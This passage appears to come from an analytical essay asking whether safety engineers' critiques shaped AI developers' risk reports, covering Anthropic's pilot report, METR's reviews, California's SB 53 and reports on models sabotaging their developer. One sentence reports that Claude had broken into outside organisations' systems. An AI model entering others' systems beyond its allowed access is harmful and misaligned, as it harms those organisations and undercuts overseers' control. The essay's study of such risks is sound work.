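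Better numbers would not fully satisfy Dobbe and colleagues, because the people who calculate the probability of a catastrophe must first decide what counts as one. The planners of the ambulance service similarly had to decide whose waiting time mattered.

### Whether the engineers changed the companies

*Hard Choices* passes the first check because it came out before the companies' risk reports. The review by Bareis and colleagues fails it, having appeared three months after Anthropic's pilot report. Neither critique passes the third check. Bowman and colleagues explained the pilot as practice for obligations that Anthropic's own scaling policy might later impose. That policy dates from 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop the idea behind it. Engineering did influence the form of the reports, since AI safety researchers have openly adapted structured safety arguments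 from older industries. But they could do this without accepting the engineers' charge that the model is the wrong thing to study.

Regulation explains part of the change. In September 2025, a month before the pilot report, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law gives companies a reason to continue, but it can't explain the thresholds they had adopted two years earlier. Amodei says that Anthropic also played a key role in shaping the law and argued for a stronger version.

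Commercial deployment and more capable models explain more of the companies' risk reporting than the safety engineers' criticism does. Anthropic had incidents to investigate, and outside organisations to notify, because Claude had broken into those organisations' systems. In 2021, models could hardly act on their own, so there would have been little to examine in a report on whether a model might sabotage its developer. By 2026, four companies were using agents capable enough for METR to assess, regardless of what each company had heard from its critics. METR justified its preference for assessing companies regularly by what the pilot had shown was possible with deeper access, although the preference looks like a concession to system safety.

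Navaie's proposal is a clearer case. Navaie cites Leveson for the principle that safety depends on how people develop and use a system, and uses it to justify rules for the whole research record. The critique's effect on this proposal passes all four checks, though the critique led Navaie to ask for more quantification.

METR's own criticism has had the most direct effect on the companies' documents. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the text. Its review of the Opus 4.6 report had followed a similar course two months earlier. The revisions very probably pass all four checks. But METR had asked for better arguments about what the models can and will do, and none of the eight claims in the August report concerns who should decide how much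 risk is acceptable.
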